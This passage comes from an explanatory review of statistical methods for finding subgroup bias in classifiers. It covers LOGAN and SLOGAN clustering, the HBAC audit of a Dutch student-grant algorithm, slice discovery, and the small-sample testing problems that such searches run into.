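LOGAN's race gaps also become very large, and their direction varies between clusters. The model is more accurate on comments that mention black people in five of the flagged clusters, by 22 to 34 points, and on comments that mention white people in the other three, by 14 to 37 points. Rearranging comments would tend to produce this pattern, as the swap in the earlier invented example did, but real biases in opposite directions would look the same in the table.

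Fine-tuned embeddings probably make such rearrangement easy. In *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection*, Otey, Biester and Wilson (2025) fine-tuned a similar model to detect hate speech and ran K-Means on the 196 English test examples it got wrong. When they used embeddings from the model's last layer, the clusters followed the predicted label, and 97% of the examples had the label most common in their cluster. When they used embeddings from a separate model built to capture sentence meaning, the clusters mostly grouped the errors by the people under attack.

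Otey and colleagues also showed volunteers four examples from one cluster and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The volunteers chose correctly 28% of the time with the fine-tuned embeddings and 68% with the sentence embeddings, compared with 20% expected from guessing. So two comments that are close together in a fine-tuned embedding space may have little in common except how the classifier labels them.

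The K-Means clusters in Zhao and Chang's fine-tuned space look consistent with this. On comments that mention men, accuracy is 99% in several clusters and 26% in another. That last cluster presumably consists largely of harmless comments that the model calls toxic, or toxic comments that it calls harmless. When clusters match the model's predictions so closely, a gap between groups may reflect how many of each group's comments are really toxic more than any shared subject.

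### The image test

The second experiment uses MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Zhao and Chang took their set-up from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), in which Wang, Zhao and colleagues inferred the gender of the people in each photograph from its captions. The model, a standard image-recognition network called ResNet-50, predicts which objects a photograph contains, with "person" excluded. There are 22,800 training images and 5,400 test images, and the audit covers the 26 objects with more than 100 test images each.

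For each object, Zhao and Chang compared accuracy between images of men and images of women. The global comparison finds a gap of at least 5 points for 14 of the 26 objects. K-Means finds a gap this large for 19 objects and LOGAN for 21.

Some increase would occur with any model, because the global comparison gives each object one chance to pass the threshold, while clustering gives it several, each with fewer images and so more noise. If every cluster had a 20% chance of passing, an object with five independent clusters would have a 67% chance that at least one passed. Zhao and Chang don't report cluster sizes for the images, so readers can't repeat the calculations they can do with the toxicity tables. Small groups of women are likely to be a problem, since men outnumber women by 16,225 to 6,601 in Wang and colleagues' training images.

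Averaged over the 26 objects, LOGAN and K-Means differ little. LOGAN flags 35.7% of clusters as biased and K-Means flags 34.0%, with almost identical inertia (a ratio of 1.001). LOGAN's biased clusters hold fewer of the images, 54.9% against 57.7%. With both methods, the biased clusters are larger than average, since they make up about a third of the clusters but hold more than half of the images. This is slight evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, because noise produces large gaps most easily in small clusters. But the size difference could also arise because a cluster needs 20 examples from each group to be scored, if clusters too small to score still count in the total.

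Zhao and Chang write that images in the most biased clusters often show a handbag in a street scene, and that the model is then more likely to predict correctly that the person is a woman. But they describe the task as predicting objects, not the person's gender. Wang and colleagues trained some models to predict objects alone and others to predict gender as well, so the remark may refer to one of the latter. Or Zhao and Chang may have meant that the model recognises handbags more accurately when a woman is in the picture. The paper gives sample photographs but no accuracy figures for these clusters, so either reading is possible.

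## Later methods for finding and testing hidden subgroups

### SLOGAN

SLOGAN, published in 2022 by Ovalle and colleagues, including Zhao and Chang, adapts LOGAN to medical models by accounting for how ill each patient is. A hospital model may be less accurate for one group only because more patients in that group are gravely ill and hard to predict. SLOGAN therefore adds a term that penalises clusters in which the two groups differ in their SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure. It counts a cluster as biased only if the groups differ by at least 10 points in accuracy and at most 0.8 in SOFA score.

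As printed, the severity term compares the groups' total scores. If a cluster contains 10 patients from one group and 20 from the other, and each patient scores 5, the totals are 50 and 100, so the term penalises the cluster even though everyone in it is equally ill. This may be a notation error, since a limit of 0.8 makes more sense for averages.

Ovalle and colleagues audited a neural network that predicts which patients will die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and covered 1,581 patients for training, 393 for validation and 309 for testing. The researchers grouped patients by 12 attributes, including ethnicity, insurance and chronic illness, but examined diabetes most closely. The table shows overall accuracy, then the largest gap each clustering method found.

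| Measured on | Accuracy with diabetes | Accuracy without diabetes | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 75.0% | 84.1% | 9.1 |
| K-Means cluster | 55.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 |
| LOGAN cluster | 60.0% | 88.0% | 28.0 |
| SLOGAN cluster | 54.5% | 91.7% | 37.1 |

Ovalle and colleagues chose SLOGAN's settings to give the largest gaps, so a large gap is partly a result of the tuning. The groups are also tiny. Ovalle and colleagues don't give cluster sizes, but 54.5% and 91.7% match 6 correct predictions out of 11 and 11 out of 12. The true counts could be at most about twice as large, because SLOGAN's two biased clusters for diabetes together hold only 15% of the patients. With 11 and 12 patients, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.07. Doubling the counts would bring it below 0.01, but neither p-value is corrected for the search that produced the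 cluster.

The results for sex also call for caution. "Assigned male at birth" and "assigned female at birth" divide these patients into the same two groups, so an audit should give the same result under either label. SLOGAN flagged 25% of clusters under the first label and 13% under the second. Under the second, the biased clusters held only about 4% of the patients, or roughly a dozen people, and had an average gap of 39 points, even though the settings chosen for that label did not reward gaps. LOGAN's original minimum of 20 examples per group would have excluded clusters this small.

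Averaged over the 12 attributes, the gap in biased clusters was 34.2 points for SLOGAN, 21.5 for LOGAN and 12.5 for K-Means. The K-Means average is low partly because it counts as zero the four attributes for which K-Means found no biased clusters. Over the other eight, the average is about 19 points.

Ovalle and colleagues see some support for SLOGAN in the medical literature. The records of the worst diabetes cluster prominently featured words such as "sputum", "intubated" and "acinetobacter" (a bacterium that causes hospital infections). Severe diabetes can lead to infections and breathing problems, so the cluster plausibly contains patients with serious complications. This is much weaker evidence that the model is less accurate for such patients in general. Establishing that would require testing the model on more of them.

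### An audit without group labels

LOGAN and SLOGAN both require each example's group membership, which privacy law often prevents auditors from obtaining. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried clustering without it. They audited an algorithm that the Dutch education agency used from 2012 to 2023 to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming a grant for living away from their parents. It computed a risk score mainly from type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

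Holstege and colleagues used Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering (HBAC), a 2021 method. HBAC starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which a chosen measure varies most. Here the measure was whether the algorithm rated a student as high risk. Accuracy was impractical because the agency had checked the true outcome for only 3,179 students. After the search, the auditors used national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background. For 2014 they found three clusters among 214,599 students.

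| Students in cluster | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Students in the last cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The clusters unsurprisingly differ in risk rating, since the auditors formed them using the three characteristics that largely determined the score. It is more informative that clusters with a larger share of students rated high risk also have a larger estimated share of students with a non-European background. This gave the auditors a reason to investigate a particular form of discrimination, although the clusters alone could not establish it.

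The comparison here is between whole clusters, whereas LOGAN compares two groups within a cluster. In this case, two students with the same education, age and distance from home received nearly the same score, whatever their background. An audit that compared high-risk ratings only among similar students would therefore have found almost no gap. The discrimination arose because students with a non-European background more often had the characteristics that raised the score. This produced a global gap with little or no local gap, so a search for local bias alone could have missed the discrimination.

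### Testing clusters on held-out data

Holstege and colleagues also used simulations to test how often HBAC finds bias that does not exist. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 people in five clusters, and gave the bias measure the same expected value in every cluster. HBAC still produced clusters that differed substantially on the data used for the search. These differences disappeared on data held out from the search. When the researchers built in real differences between clusters, these remained visible on the held-out data, though the method was slightly less likely to detect them.

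The remedy is *sample splitting*, which uses one part of the data to find clusters and another to test them. In the Dutch audit, Holstege and colleagues held out 20% of the students. Among these, 49.5% of students in the highest-risk cluster had a high-risk rating, compared with 14.0% of students outside it. The middle cluster differed from the rest by only 2 percentage points, but this difference was still highly significant because the held-out sample was so large (42,920 students). A small p-value therefore does not mean that a difference is large enough to matter.

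Even with sample splitting, testing several clusters at once raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. The Bonferroni correction reduced the false-alarm rate in the simulations to 5% or less, but made real differences harder to detect.

The simulations tested HBAC, not LOGAN, so they do not show how much LOGAN exaggerates gaps. The problem could well be worse for LOGAN. HBAC uses the bias measure mainly to decide which cluster to split, while LOGAN's objective rewards moving individual errors between clusters, as in the earlier swap example. The same precautions would work for either method. For LOGAN, an auditor could proceed as follows:

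1. Divide the labelled test examples at random into a search set and a held-out set.
2. Run LOGAN on the search set, making every choice there, including $k$ and $\lambda$.
3. Fix the cluster centres and assign each held-out example to the nearest one, without looking at whether the model classified it correctly.
4. Measure the accuracy gap between the two groups in each cluster, and correct the p-values for the number of clusters tested.

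The third step follows the rule that Holstege and colleagues added to HBAC. It would put some held-out examples in different clusters from those LOGAN would, because LOGAN also uses the model's errors to assign examples. This is an advantage, since an auditor wants to find regions that can be recognised before the model makes mistakes.

The main drawback of testing on held-out comments is the amount of data it requires. Zhao and Chang's race audit has only 441 comments that mention black people. Holding out 20% would give about 88 for testing, or 11 per cluster if they were spread evenly over eight clusters. Suppose the model's true accuracy in a cluster is 76% for one group and 56% for the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, an auditor needs about 85 held-out comments from each group in that cluster when testing it alone, and about 140 when correcting for eight clusters.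 For a gap between 80% and 70%, the auditor needs about 290 and 470.

More data may be available in this case, because Civil Comments has more than twice as many comments with identity labels as Zhao and Chang used for training. The held-out set could therefore be much larger, although only some of the remaining comments mention race. The SLOGAN study, with 309 hospital patients, has no similar pool of unused data.

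### Slice discovery

*Slice discovery*, a related field, is the search for coherent subsets of data on which a model performs badly. Domino, a well-known method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, clusters embeddings using information about the model's errors, as LOGAN does. Unlike LOGAN, it looks for clusters with high overall error and needs no demographic labels.

Slice discovery and a search for local group bias can find different regions. Suppose a model is 80% accurate overall. A region where it is 60% accurate for both men and women is a good candidate for slice discovery but has no local group bias. A region where it is 98% accurate for men and 88% for women has a 10-point gap, but slice discovery would probably miss it because the model is more accurate there than it is overall.

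With both approaches, a person still has to work out what the examples in a region have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained an image-recognition model on MS-COCO, the photograph collection Zhao and Chang had used, and ran Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, on photographs containing one of five objects, such as a train or broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices and described in words where they thought the model failed. As a baseline, a third of the slices were random samples of the model's errors.

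The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on those photographs than on photographs of the same object in general. Of the descriptions with enough matching photographs to check, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the baseline. Only Domino's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant.

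Participants were no more likely to describe a slice correctly when it looked coherent. When a description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for Domino and PlaneSpot slices overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods may pick out the failures within a group and omit its successes. For example, a slice might contain many photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong, even though it gets most such photographs right. People also interpreted the same slice differently. All three participants who saw a slice gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two methods.

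Zhao and Chang used topic words and sample photographs to interpret LOGAN's clusters. Words such as "supremacist" and "kkk" suggest that the toxicity classifier has a particular problem with comments on white supremacy that mention black people. Testing that description would mean collecting new comments on the subject and comparing the model's accuracy for the two groups. Assigning held-out comments to the nearest cluster centre tests whether the gap exists in that region of the embedding space, but not whether the auditor has described the region correctly.

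### Large gaps and strong evidence

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches combinations of recorded attributes, such as women aged 20 to 29, for subgroups on which a classifier's AUC differs from its AUC on the whole dataset. Each subgroup has a readable description, but SubROC can find only subgroups that the recorded attributes can express. As part of the method, it tests each candidate on separate validation data, comparing it with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and the same mix of positive and negative cases. It then corrects for multiple testing by limiting the expected share of false discoveries among the results.

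A basic search for the worst AUC mostly found noise. Across five datasets, only one of the 25 top-ranked subgroups passed the test. On Adult, a set of US census records, the top five averaged 27 people and had an AUC 0.92 below that of the whole dataset, but none passed. Siegl and colleagues then gave more weight to subgroups that were large and had a balanced mix of outcomes, and reduced the overlap between subgroups. With these changes, 77 of the top 100 on Adult passed. The top five now averaged 6,492 people, and their AUC was only 0.06 below the dataset's.

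LOGAN's objective ignores cluster size, a weakness it shares with the basic search. Weighting each gap by the size of the smaller group in the cluster would probably make the results more reliable. But it would also make serious harm to a small group easier to miss, so an auditor would still have to decide how much weight to give size.

Another approach adapts the test to the size of the group. Ferrara and colleagues use a standard large-sample test when each group has at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions. For smaller counts they use a Bayesian calculation. They first assume that all possible rates are equally likely, then update this assumption with the observed counts to get a range for the gap. They count a disparity as significant if this range excludes zero.

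For accuracy in LOGAN's worst race cluster, the Bayesian method would give a 95% range of roughly 2 to 40 points, almost the same as the ordinary interval. The method accounts for small samples but does not correct for choosing the worst of eight clusters or for using errors to form the clusters.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show that a larger gap between groups can have weaker evidence behind it. They generated artificial patient records for 16 diseases and compared a model's error rates across 15 attributes. The gap between racial groups averaged 0.274 and was significant for 11 of the diseases. The gap by food security was smaller, at 0.185, but was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease on average, while the smaller food-security group had 123.

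Roy and colleagues therefore calculated a *minimum detectable effect* for each attribute, the smallest gap that a test would have an 80% chance of finding. For a rate near 30% and $n$ positive cases in each group, it is roughly

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{n}}.$$

With nine cases, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.60, more than twice the observed racial gap; with 123, it is about 0.16. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable effect raised the rank correlation with how often the gap was significant from 0.56 to 0.78. The largest gap, 0.703, was between combinations of race and insurance, and the smallest group had only about three positive cases. Roy and colleagues had not planned a test for such combinations, so they report this gap without treating it as a finding.

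*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measures the opposite risk, that the test will miss a real gap. In its simulations, the model identified 85% of positive cases in the main population but only 70% in some subgroups. The test detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when a subgroup had five positive cases, 52% when it had 30 and 95% when it had 120. At five cases the test was almost useless, since it also flagged about 7% of the subgroups in a related simulation that had no gap.

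The paper also proposes a score called *significant excess*, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. In LOGAN's worst race cluster, the gap is 21.5 points but the significant excess is about 2, even before correcting for the search. If LOGAN's objective rewarded this excess instead of the raw gap, it would favour tiny clusters less. The clusters could still fit chance patterns in the errors, so the results would need testing on held-out data.

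A model can score zero and still be biased. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling a subgroup unresolved if its gap fails the test, and reporting the raw gap with its interval, the number of cases and the smallest gap the test could have detected. An auditor can then collect more data or combine related subgroups. For groups that remain too small, the paper recommends examining how the system makes decisions and which features it uses. The Dutch algorithm could be examined this way because its formula multiplied the risk score by 1.2 for students in the lowest levels of vocational education and by 0.8 for those at university. Anyone who knew that students with a non-European background were more often in vocational education could have seen the problem without running a cluster search.
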